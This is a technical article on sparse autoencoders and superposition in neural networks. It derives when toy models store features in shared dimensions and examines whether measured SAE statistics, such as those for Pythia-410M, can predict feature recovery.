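# Predicting when sparse dictionary methods will recover a neural network's features

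## What has to be predicted: superposition, readability and recovery

Sparse dictionary methods break the internal activity of a neural network into parts that people can interpret one at a time. They are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's inner workings produce its behaviour. The most common is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to decades of work on sparse coding, which describes each item of data as a sum of a few elements from a large stock. In 2024 researchers scaled SAEs up to the large commercial language models GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing one openly released set of SAEs took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Results have been uneven, so it would help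 to predict, from a few statistics of the data and the network, whether an SAE has a fair chance of finding the right parts.

### Features and directions

A network processes its input layer by layer. Each layer represents the input as m numbers, called activations, where m is the layer's width. These numbers form a vector h in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers sometimes use "feature" for the property and sometimes for the thing inside the network that carries it. Here, "feature" means the property, and the feature's direction is what carries it.

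That each feature has a direction is itself an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. On this view the activations are approximately a weighted sum:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input (zero when the feature is absent) and wᵢ is its direction. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an image network that was given a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The activations for the first two pictures added up to nearly the activations for the third, but the raw pixels did not add up in this way. One direction per feature is the default assumption, although some concepts fit it less well. Language models place weekdays and months on circles, and researchers still dispute whether such a circle is one two-dimensional feature or several ordinary ones squeezed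 together.

To read feature i, one takes the dot product of h with wᵢ. If all the directions are orthogonal (at right angles) and have length one, this returns xᵢ exactly, because every other feature contributes zero. But orthogonal directions are linearly independent, and a space of m dimensions has room for only m independent vectors. A plane holds two perpendicular directions, and any third must lean towards or away from at least one of them. Superposition means representing more than m features anyway, by letting their directions overlap. The price is interference. The reading of feature i becomes

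wᵢ·h = ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features. Inactive features have xⱼ = 0 and add nothing, so interference stays low when few features are active at once.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) tightens the definition with two conditions. Each feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and some decoder (a function that estimates the strengths from h) must recover every feature in the set to within a small error. Two overlapping features in a layer of width 100 could meet both conditions, so showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions also requires showing that the set has more than m features.

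Four numbers describe how crowded a layer is. The feature count n is the number of features in the data or represented by the network, and m is the layer's width. The firing probability p is the share of inputs on which a given feature is active. The active count k is the average number of features active on one input, so a smaller k means sparser features. When all features fire equally often, k = np. For example, if each of 10,000 features fires on one input in 200, k is 50.

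### Three features in a plane

In an example from Shi and colleagues that is small enough to check by hand, a layer of width two has three features. Their directions have length one and lie 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. The features' strengths are never negative.

If only feature 1 is active, with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, turns these into t, 0 and 0. These values match the features' true strengths exactly for every t, even though the three features share only two dimensions.

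With features 1 and 2 both active at strength t, the ReLU returns t/2, t/2 and 0, so the right features appear at half their strength. If one of the two is more than twice as strong as the other, the weaker one vanishes. A decoder that could assume at most two features were active would get both strengths right, because every point of the plane other than the centre lies either on one of the three directions or between two of them, and only one combination of those directions with non-negative strengths produces it.

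No decoder can recover the features when all three are equally active. Their directions add up to zero, so h = 0, the same as for an input with no features. Unequal strengths do not help much, since subtracting the same amount from all three leaves h unchanged. Making the features rarer does help, because all three are then active together less often. If they fire independently, this happens with probability p³, which is one input in eight at p = 0.5 and one in a thousand at p = 0.1.

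### The toy model

Trained networks do arrive at arrangements like this one. The standard demonstration comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who worked mainly at the AI company Anthropic. Their model compresses n features into m dimensions and tries to get them back:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The vector x lists the n feature strengths. W is an m × n matrix whose column i is the direction wᵢ, so multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each of the n directions. The offsets b are also learned, and a negative offset discards small amounts of interference. In the training data, each xᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error between x and y, with each feature weighted by its importance.

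Elhage and colleagues trained a ReLU model to represent 20 features in five dimensions. When the features were dense, the model gave orthogonal directions to the five most important and left out the rest. As the features became sparser, the model represented more of them, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions. The same model without the ReLU represented only the top five at every level of sparsity. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) scaled the experiment up to n = 10,000 features and k = 50, with all features equally important. Their models represented more features than dimensions at every width they report, and all 10,000 once the width m passed a critical value of the order of k log(n/k).

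The features in these experiments fire independently, which real features rarely do. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of model on words that occur together in Wikipedia text and found that overlap between feature directions can be useful when features are correlated. For example, the presence of "December" increases the model's reading for "Christmas", which is often correct because the two words tend to appear together.

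### Polysemantic neurons

In many layers, the individual coordinates are neurons. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they are not proof of it.

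If two features with values x₁ and x₂ lie along the two axes of a plane, the first neuron equals x₁ and the second equals x₂. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes the neurons equal (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so each neuron responds to both features. The rotation changes only the choice of axes. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers the original values exactly.

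Bricken and colleagues add a different kind of cause for polysemantic neurons. A single on-off neuron might have to represent four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training will therefore favor the neuron that mixes two features, even though a single neuron leaves no room for overlapping directions. This makes the number of polysemantic neurons a poor guide to how n compares with m.

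### Sparse autoencoders

If the directions need not line up with the neurons, someone has to search for them. A dictionary is a set of learned directions, usually more than m of them, whose sparse sums approximate the activations. An SAE learns the dictionary together with a quick way of computing the sums. In a form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use, with ReLU as the activation function, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

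z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations h into a sparse code z. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction in the dictionary. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents to give ĥ, an approximation of h. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. TopK SAEs, a common variant, drop the second term and keep only the largest few entries of z on each input.

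The toy model produces h from x. An SAE receives only h, and its latents are estimates of x. The SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. L0 resembles k, but it depends on a setting chosen by whoever trains the SAE, either λ or the number of entries a TopK SAE keeps. The dictionary size is also chosen, so it is not an estimate of n. Bricken and colleagues, for example, fitted dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents to the same layer of 512 neurons.

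### Four separate questions

Whether an SAE will work on a given layer depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Does the network superpose features?
2. Could a decoder that knew the directions read the features?
3. Do the activations determine the directions?
4. Does a trained SAE find them?

Explained variance is the share of the variation in h that ĥ reproduces, with 1 for a perfect reconstruction. A high value does not settle any of the four, but seems to bear on all of them, which makes them easy to confuse with one another.

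Sparse, accurate reconstruction by an SAE does not show that a layer has superposition. An SAE with 2m latents, one pointing each way along every neuron's axis, can exactly reconstruct all activations of a layer with m neurons, however many features the layer has, though the code is not sparse. If the layer has m orthogonal features that rarely fire, a reconstruction can be both sparse and perfect even though the layer has no superposition.

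Readability depends on how closely z matches x, while reconstruction depends on how closely ĥ matches h. Suppose an SAE has the three correct directions from the example in the plane, and all three features are equally active. The activations are then zero and the SAE returns zero, so the reconstruction is exact even though the code misses all three features. The number of dimensions a layer needs for its features to be readable depends on the kind of decoder allowed.

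The activations may not reveal a feature's direction, even if the feature is readable. Suppose that two features lie on perpendicular axes and their strengths follow independent normal distributions with equal variance. The activations then form a round cloud, which any two perpendicular directions reconstruct equally well, so the data can't identify the true pair. If each feature is instead zero most of the time, the points concentrate along two lines, which show the features' directions. Identifiability theorems state when sparsity is enough for the data to determine a unique set of directions, up to order and scale.

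Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that training can still fail. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and let each feature fire with probability 0.00625, so that k was 20. They then trained SAEs with the correct number of latents, 3,200, and the correct target L0, 20. BatchTopK, a popular design that picks the largest entries across a batch of inputs instead of within each one, explained about 67% of the variance, but its dictionary had close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting, so the activations contained enough information to recover the features, and BatchTopK failed because of its design or its training. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

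Reconstruction quality, whether good or poor, does not settle whether an SAE has recovered the true features. On the larger synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activations from subsets of their latents, had the best latents but poor explained variance. Another design, which picks its latents one at a time, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between true directions without learning those directions.

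### Scoring recovery when the true features are known

Recovery means that the latents match the true features in direction and fire on the same inputs. Researchers can measure it directly only when they know the true features, for example because they built the data themselves.

The usual measure for comparing directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Korznikov and colleagues took the most similar latent for each true direction and counted a similarity above 0.8 as a match. By chance alone, the closest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a similarity of about a third to a given direction. The rule allows one latent to match several features. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) raises this problem for true directions that resemble each other, and so compares methods only on data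 with the same degree of resemblance.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents and features one to one, choose the pairing with the highest total similarity, and report the average similarity over the pairs. This prevents two latents from being matched to the same feature, but the average leaves out unpaired features. Their benchmark has 16,384 features, and they recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents, so even a perfect average would leave 12,288 features without a latent.

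To measure how well a latent's firing matches a feature, one can correlate the latent's activation with the feature's strength across many inputs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this correlation to assign a true feature to each latent, then scores the latent as a detector of that feature with F1, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. A latent can score well on direction but badly on firing. In feature absorption, for example, a latent for "dog" may point the right way but not fire on golden retrievers, because a more specific latent fires instead. The L0 that gives the best directions can also differ from the one that gives the best firing, as in an audit on synthetic data cited by Shi and colleagues.

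## Computing whether a network will superpose features

If a toy model has fewer dimensions than features, each feature can get its own dimension after training, share dimensions with other features, or not be stored. Elhage and colleagues charted these outcomes for the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the firing probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the others.

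This chart is a phase diagram, like the charts in physics that show where a substance is solid, liquid or gas. The model stored only the more important of the two features when they were dense, but stored both, in opposite directions along its single dimension, when they were sparse and similarly important. The boundaries were sharp, so a small change in sparsity or importance could switch the model from one arrangement to another.

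### Why sparse features share a dimension

Shi and colleagues analyze a version of this case in which each feature is either on (1) or off (0). The two features point in opposite directions, so h = x₁ − x₂, and the decoder returns ReLU(h) for the first and ReLU(−h) for the second. Both outputs are correct unless both features are on, in which case h = 0 and the decoder returns 0 for both. This happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 2, so the average error from sharing is 2p². Storing one feature and always decoding the other as 0 gives an average error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below ½. If the decoder instead outputs the dropped feature's average value, the error from dropping it falls to p(1 − p), and the threshold falls to p = ⅓.

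To include importance in the same calculation, suppose an error on the first feature counts A ≥ 1 times as much as an error on the second. Dropping the second feature (and reading it as off) still gives an expected loss of p, while sharing now gives (A + 1)p², so sharing is better if A is less than 1/p − 1. For features that fire on one input in 200, that means any A below 199. The range shrinks as the features become denser, and at p = ½ it is empty.

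Larger models follow the same pattern. When Elhage and colleagues trained models on 400 equally important features with 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per stored feature tended to stay at 1 or at ½, the value when two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Individual features also clustered at other fractions, such as ⅔ for three features in a plane and ⅖ for five. Doubling the width doubled the number of features stored. The number of features in the data had little effect on how many were stored, as long as it was much larger than the width.

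### The kurtosis threshold

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found an exact condition for sharing in a different toy model. They measure how much of a dimension feature i takes up by its capacity,

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature whose direction is orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions have ½ each. A feature that the model drops has 0, and the capacities can't add up to more than m.

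In their model the network has to compute a weighted sum of squares, a₁x₁² + a₂x₂² + … + aₙxₙ², using only m squared terms of its own. The weight aᵢ is the importance of feature i. If the features are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − aᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The first term is the error on the squares themselves. The second comes from products such as x₁x₂, which aren't in the target but appear in the output when directions overlap. The balance between the two depends on κ, the kurtosis, which here is the average of x⁴. Kurtosis is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally large. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and sparser features have a higher one.

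Scherlis and colleagues then ask how much the loss falls when feature i gets slightly more capacity. With the lengths of the directions set to their best values, the answer is

2 [(κ − 1)aᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

per unit of capacity. If κ is above 3, this value falls as Cᵢ grows. Each feature then has diminishing returns, so it pays to divide the dimensions among many features. If κ is below 3, the value rises with Cᵢ, and the best solution gives a whole dimension to each of the m most important features and nothing to the rest. At exactly 3, every division that uses all the capacity is equally good for equally important features.

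If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and uniform on an interval centered on zero when it is nonzero, then κ = 9/(5p). The threshold of κ = 3 corresponds to p = 0.6. At p = 0.005 the kurtosis is 360, and features can share even if their importances differ by a factor of up to (κ − 1)/2, or about 180. This is close to the factor of 199 in the ReLU example, although the two models perform different tasks.

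The value 3 is specific to the quadratic model. Scherlis and colleagues also trained their model with ReLU and another common activation function, and compared it with the model of Elhage and colleagues, using six features in three or five dimensions. Storage was still all-or-nothing at mild sparsity, and features still shared dimensions at high sparsity, but the boundaries between the two differed. With three dimensions, a feature in the model of Elhage and colleagues could share even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. The exact threshold is therefore a poor guide to real networks. But sharing requires little sparsity in both of the cases solved by hand, where equally important features share even if they fire on as many as a third of inputs.

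### Deriving the critical width

These conditions can be used to predict whether features will share dimensions, but not how many features a model will store when there are thousands. Guo and colleagues estimated this number for the ReLU model by comparing the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from keeping it. In their main setting, all features are equally important and fire independently with probability p = k/n. The strength of an active feature is uniform between 0 and 2, so its mean is 1 and its mean square is 4/3. They assume the model keeps r features, with directions of equal length, and drops the other n − r entirely.

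When the model drops a feature, its best output for that feature is a constant equal to the feature's average value, p. This leaves a mean squared error of (4/3)p − p², which is almost exactly (4/3)p for sparse features and does not depend on the width m.

**The amount of interference.** On a typical input, rk/n of the kept features are active, and each adds some error to the reading of every other feature. The size of this error depends on how much the directions overlap. A classical result, the Welch bound, states that the average squared overlap between r directions of length one in m dimensions is at least (r − m)/(m(r − 1)). This is about 1/m when r is much larger than m, which is also the value for random directions. The contributions of the active features add up like independent random errors, so the interference has a variance of about

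s² = (4/3) × (rk/n) × (1/m)

The model can suppress interference by adding a negative offset, −βs, before the ReLU, which removes any interference smaller than βs from the output. The offset has to be large because most features are inactive on any one input, and interference can leak through on each of them. But the offset also lowers the readings of the active features. The model can partly correct this by making the directions slightly longer, which leaves an error of about β²s²/4 on each active feature with this distribution of strengths.

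The best offset keeps the leakage no larger than the damage. Only a share k/n of features is active, so the chance that interference exceeds the offset has to fall to roughly k/n. If the interference follows a normal distribution, this chance falls approximately as e^(−β²/2), which gives β² ≈ 2 ln(n/k). The offset therefore has to rise with the number of inactive features per active one, and this relationship produces the logarithm in the final formula.

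Multiplying the probability p that a feature is active by the error β²s²/4 gives the cost of keeping a feature:

(2/3) p × (r/n) × (k/m) × ln(n/k)

**The balance.** Write ρ = r/n for the share of features the model keeps. The average loss per feature is ρ times the cost of keeping one plus (1 − ρ) times the cost of dropping one:

(2/3) p ρ² (k/m) ln(n/k) + (4/3) p (1 − ρ)

The first term grows with the square of ρ because every additional feature also adds interference to those already there. Setting the derivative to zero gives

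ρ = m / (k ln(n/k))

The share of features the model keeps grows with the width until it reaches 1 at the critical width m* = k ln(n/k). If we ignored the interference each feature causes for the others and just compared the two losses with all features kept, we would get half this width.

With n = 10,000 and k = 50, ln(n/k) = ln 200 ≈ 5.3, so k ln(n/k) is about 265. The constant in front is 1 for this distribution of strengths, but it is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. In the general formula, m* rises as the strengths of active features become more variable, but in trained models it falls. Solving the same two-group model numerically, without the approximations that hold only for very large numbers, reproduces the fall. For a real layer, m* is therefore k ln(n/k) times an unknown constant of order one. The same expression appears in compressed sensing, which studies how many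 measurements are enough to recover a sparse signal.

The formula is much more sensitive to k than to n. Raising n from 10,000 to a million, with k still at 50, raises k ln(n/k) from 265 to 495. Doubling k to 100, with n still at 10,000, raises it almost as much, to 461. Someone who knows the feature count only to within a factor of 100 can still make a useful estimate, provided the active count is right.

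### What trained models with 10,000 features do

Guo and colleagues tested the theory by training the toy model at many widths. They started every feature with a random vector of length one, so the model could drop a feature only by shrinking its vector during training. They also checked that training for longer changed nothing, which matters because under-training can be mistaken for superposition.

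In narrow models, the lengths split into two groups, one near zero and one of order one, even though the features were statistically identical. As the width increased, more features joined the second group, until the first disappeared. Guo and colleagues define m* as the smallest width at which only the second group remains. For n = 10,000 and k = 50, they classify all widths from 350 upwards as full representation, so the constant in front of k ln(n/k) is at most about 1.3 in that case. When they changed k and plotted the results against m divided by k ln(n/k), the transitions coincided. Runs from different random starts gave almost the same results.

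To count the stored features, they used

r = (Σ ‖wᵢ‖²)² / Σ ‖wᵢ‖⁴

which equals j if j features have directions of the same length and the others have length zero. By this count, the number of features per dimension, r/m, was above 1 throughout and peaked around the transition. At m = 350 the model had about 29 features per dimension, and narrower models that had dropped some of the features still had more features than dimensions.

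Under these conditions, a model without superposition cannot be the best one. Suppose a model stores m features on m perpendicular axes and drops the rest. It can always add one more feature by pointing it in the opposite direction to one already stored. This removes the error from dropping that feature, about (4/3)p, but adds an error that occurs only when both features in the pair are active, which has probability p². With the strengths used here and p = 0.005, the error removed is about 200 times the error added.

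**Comparing m with the critical width m* therefore predicts how many features the layer keeps, not whether it superposes them.** If the features are sparse and independent and outnumber the dimensions, we should expect superposition both below and above m*. Below m*, some features of the data are missing from the activations, so no SAE can find them. Above m*, all the features are present, but the layer may hold many times more features than dimensions, so an SAE still has to separate overlapping directions.

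The loss behaves differently on the two sides. Well below m*, most of it comes from dropped features. It is about (4/3)k/n, or 0.0067 for n = 10,000 and k = 50, and it depends only weakly on the width. Well above m*, all of it comes from interference, and the theory gives

(2/3) × k²/(mn) × ln(n/k)

For a width of 1,000 this is about 0.0009, and doubling the width halves it. Doubling k from 50 to 100 multiplies the loss by about 3.5, whereas doubling k well below m* only doubles the loss. In the full-representation phase, the trained models did slightly better than the theory predicted. Guo and colleagues traced most of the gap to the assumption that interference follows a normal distribution. Training arranges the directions so that large positive interference is rarer than a normal distribution implies, and only positive interference gets past the ReLU.

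### When some features fire more often than others

In real data some features are common and others are rare. Guo and colleagues modelled this by making the firing probability of the i-th most common feature proportional to i^(−ε), so that all features are equally likely to fire when ε = 0 and the probabilities become more unequal as ε increases. They kept the average number of active features fixed as they changed ε.

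The critical width rose with ε. Dropping a rare feature raises the loss only slightly, so the model kept the common features first and the rarest last, and it needed more width to keep them all. The loss fell as ε rose because common features took up a larger share of the dimensions and had less interference, which lowered the loss more than crowding the rare features raised it. Elhage and colleagues had found the same pattern with five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane. The other features moved away from one that was made to fire more often and toward one that was made to fire less often. When that feature became rare enough, the model dropped it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs.

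A small experiment in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (Jain, 2024) agrees in part. With five features and two dimensions, models with uniform sparsity could store all five features, but none with unequal sparsity did. With 80 features and 20 dimensions, the lengths of the directions also suggested that models stored fewer features when sparsity was unequal. But when all features were equally important, the models dropped the densest features, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found.

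The two results may apply to different ranges of feature frequency. In one example from Guo and colleagues, with n = 10,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.2, even the most common feature fires on only about one input in 200. A feature that is active on most inputs, by contrast, interferes with the others nearly all the time. One reader of Jain's post suggested that leaving out a dense feature frees enough room for several sparse ones. Another suggested that the model can use the offset alone to capture a feature that is almost always on. No experiment yet supports either explanation, so when some features are dense, it is safer not to rely on the rule that rare features are left out first.

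The rule also works only when the firing probabilities are not too unequal. The split between kept and dropped features was clear for ε up to about 1. At ε = 2 the two groups had merged even in narrow models, and the lengths of the directions changed gradually from common to rare features. There is then no single width at which the layer becomes complete, so m* is no longer meaningful.

### Dense features and linear decoders

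The derivation of m* assumes that k is much smaller than n. As features become denser, interference occurs on most inputs and the ReLU can no longer easily remove it. Elhage and colleagues found that with fully dense features the ReLU model behaves like principal component analysis, which keeps the m directions along which the data vary most. Their model with 20 dense features of unequal importance therefore kept only the five most important. A layer can thus have n far above m without any superposition.

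When features are independent and vary equally, a linear decoder can recover at most m features' worth of variance from m dimensions, at any level of sparsity. Overlapping the feature directions does not raise this total. For two on-off features in one dimension, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear decoder explains exactly half the variance of each feature, however rarely they fire. The total is the same as storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other.

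In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved how much a nonlinear decoder can help. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power t^q, such as t³, because powers are easier to analyse. They also removed the offset and made the feature distribution symmetric around zero. They then measured how far the best model can reduce the loss below that of always outputting zero.

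Without superposition, or with a linear decoder, the reduction is of order pm. With superposition and at least m^q features, it is at most a constant times p·m^q and at least a constant times the smaller of p·m^q and m·p^(1/q). When p is below m^(−q), both bounds are of order p·m^q, so the reduction is larger than without superposition by a factor of order m^(q−1). With t³ and 10 dimensions, this factor is 100, up to constants that the theorem does not specify.

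These bounds are theorems, so they don't depend on whether training found the best solution or on a normal approximation for the interference. However, they determine the size of the gain only when the features are so sparse that, on average, at most one of the m^q features in the construction is active at a time. For denser features, the gap between the upper and lower bounds grows, and numerical experiments with widths of 10 and 15 left the behaviour unclear. The case of n = 10,000 and k = 50 still depends on the approximations and experiments of Guo and colleagues.

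### Correlated features

Correlations can move the critical width in either direction. Guo and colleagues considered features that fire in bursts, so that the number of active features varies more between inputs than it would if the features were independent. With an average of 20 active features out of 10,000, the critical width rose as this variation increased, because interference is much greater on inputs with many active features. They point out that this trend must eventually break down, because a single direction can represent all the features if they always fire together with the same strength.

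Elhage and colleagues studied small groups of features that fire together. Their models gave these features orthogonal directions if there was room, and otherwise placed them side by side. If there wasn't enough room even for that, the models merged two features a and b into one direction for their sum and discarded the difference. In an experiment with three pairs of features, the very sparse models kept all six directions, and the pairs gradually merged as the features became denser. When features never fired together, the models tended to point them in opposite directions.

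An SAE trained on a layer that merges two features could at best find one direction for the pair. Counting the pair as two features would overstate how many features the layer holds.

Prieto and colleagues describe a case they call linear superposition, in which features don't need to be sparse to overlap. If the strengths of n features vary in only m independent ways, m dimensions contain all the information about them, and a linear decoder can read each strength exactly even though the features' directions overlap. This does not contradict the result that linear models gain nothing from overlap, because that result holds for independent features.

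They demonstrated the effect with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months of the year. Models with a linear decoder arranged the features on a circle. Models with a ReLU also did this with fewer than 6 dimensions, but arranged the features in opposite pairs with between 6 and 10 dimensions. With 12 dimensions, they gave each feature its own dimension.

Training settings also influence which solution a model reaches. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours the linear solution, especially in narrow layers. Filtering interference with a ReLU requires a direction of about length one for every stored feature, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of stored features. In the linear solution, they add up to only m. In models trained on the 10,000 most frequent words of a Wikipedia dataset, words with related meanings clustered together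 at a width of 200. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

For a network trained on natural data, n and k are not enough to predict how many features a layer can store. Two datasets with the same n and k can need layers of very different widths if the features of one are largely redundant.

### Mixed neurons in layers with room to spare

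All the calculations so far explain overlap as a response to a shortage of dimensions. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues argue that neurons can also come to respond to several unrelated features by accident, even when there are more than enough neurons for all the features. Both causes can operate in the same network.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises how features can come to share a neuron even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The random initial weights align some features with the same neuron by chance, and regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights or activations small) and noise in the neurons can contribute early in training. Later training strengthens the overlap, and the result can be stable.

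Features are most likely to remain superposed when their overlap adds little to the loss. Two features that point in opposite directions along one neuron interfere only when both are active, so if they never occur together, separating them would not reduce the loss. Superposition should become less likely as the features co-occur more often.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that, in another toy model, wider layers had more neurons devoted to a single feature. Many neurons were already devoted to one feature before neurons outnumbered features. After that point, adding more neurons reduced the loss only a little further and mostly added single-feature neurons. Together, the two sets of results suggest that mixing becomes less common in wider layers but need not vanish when m exceeds n.

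## Measuring feature count and sparsity in a trained network

The formula for the critical width, k ln(n/k), depends on the number of features, n, and the number active at once, k. Whoever generates the data for the toy model chooses both numbers, but neither is visible in a trained network. Researchers have tried to estimate them by counting the latents of an SAE, measuring how evenly activity is spread across those latents, and counting tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

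### Input dimensions are not features

Each coordinate of the toy model's input x is one feature, so the input has exactly n dimensions. In real data, the number of properties a network could represent has no fixed relation to the number of input coordinates.

A single number between 0 and 1 can have a thousand features. For example, we can divide the interval into a thousand equal parts and define a feature for each part that is 1 when the number falls in it and 0 otherwise. If the number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, this one-dimensional input has n = 1,000 and k = 1. Whether a network represents any of these features depends on its task. It needs all of them to look up a different answer for each part, but it can double the number without using any of them.

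Data can also have far fewer useful features than input dimensions. A picture of a lamp that is either on or off may have a million pixels but only one useful feature. Real images are less extreme, but *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) cites estimates that popular image datasets have an intrinsic dimension of at most about 40, even though the images contain thousands of pixels. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways the data vary locally. It can't substitute for n either, because 40 degrees of freedom can support a very large number of nonlinear features, just as one degree of freedom did in the example above.

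Even for a given layer, the feature count depends on how we define representing a feature. Shi and colleagues count how many features per dimension a single decoder can read to within a chosen error. For two rare on-off features that share one dimension, the count is 2 with a ReLU decoder but 0 with a linear decoder that must explain more than half of each feature's variance. Any feature count reported for a real layer therefore depends on a choice of decoder and error tolerance, even if the choice is unstated.

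### Counting live latents in Pythia-410M

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) is the most direct attempt to put measured numbers into the formula. Distillation means training a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher", and Sarkar and Deka wanted to know how narrow a student can be before it has to drop some of the teacher's features. Their teacher was Pythia-410M, an open language model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024.

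They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the activations at layers 8, 12 and 16, using 300 million tokens of text. They counted a latent as live if its firing frequency was above 1 in 100,000. At layer 12 they found 28,665 live latents and an L0 of 218.3. They treated the number of live latents, F, as the feature count and L0/F as the firing probability p of every feature.

Their theory takes from compressed sensing an estimate of how many features each dimension can hold:

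g = 1 / (p ln(1/p))

The critical width is then F/g. Substituting p = L0/F gives

F × (L0/F) × ln(F/L0) = L0 ln(F/L0)

This is the expression for m* from the toy model, with F in place of n, L0 in place of k and a constant of 1. For layer 12 it gives 218.3 × ln(131.3), or 1,065. The values for layers 8 and 16 are 1,147 and 1,186. All three are above the real width of 1,024, so Sarkar and Deka conclude that the teacher itself is in superposition.

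If every live latent were a separate feature, that conclusion would follow without the formula, because 28,665 is greater than 1,024. Comparing 1,065 with 1,024 helps assess whether the layer has room for all its features, but the two numbers differ by only 4%, and the formula's constant is known only to within an order of magnitude.

As with k and n in the toy model, the result is much more sensitive to L0 than to F:

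| Case | F | L0 | L0 ln(F/L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 as measured | 28,665 | 218.3 | 1,065 |
| All 32,768 latents live | 32,768 | 218.3 | 1,094 |
| F doubled | 57,330 | 218.3 | 1,216 |
| L0 reduced by 5% | 28,665 | 207.4 | 1,022 |
| L0 of 100 | 28,665 | 100 | 566 |

Doubling F changes the critical width by 14%. Reducing L0 by 5% is enough to bring the critical width below the layer's real width, and an L0 of 100 nearly halves it. But L0 depends on the sparsity penalty λ, which Sarkar and Deka set to 0.0008. With a larger λ, the same procedure could have found that the layer was wider than the critical width.

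An L0 of 100 would not be unusual. Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* describes a released set of SAEs, all for the same language model, with target L0 values from 10–20 ("small") to 60–150 ("large") and dictionaries from about 16,000 to a million latents. If all latents are live, the formula gives about 74 for the smallest dictionary at an L0 of 10 and about 700 with the same dictionary at an L0 of 150. Enlarging the dictionary to a million latents at an L0 of 10 raises the result only from 74 to 115.

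One could try to find the right L0 before applying the formula, but this would mean knowing k, the quantity that L0 was supposed to measure. (A wrong L0 can also cause an SAE to learn the wrong directions.)

The measurements for Pythia-410M are not entirely consistent either. Sarkar and Deka give the L0 of layer 8 as about 7,400 in their description of the training, but as 234.9 in their results table. The first figure would put the critical width at about 10,600, ten times the width of the layer. They also report that 15–40% of the latents died at layers 12 and 16, while the live counts in the table imply 11–13%. Different thresholds might explain the discrepancy in dead latents, but are unlikely to explain the one in L0.

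### Why live latents are a poor count of features

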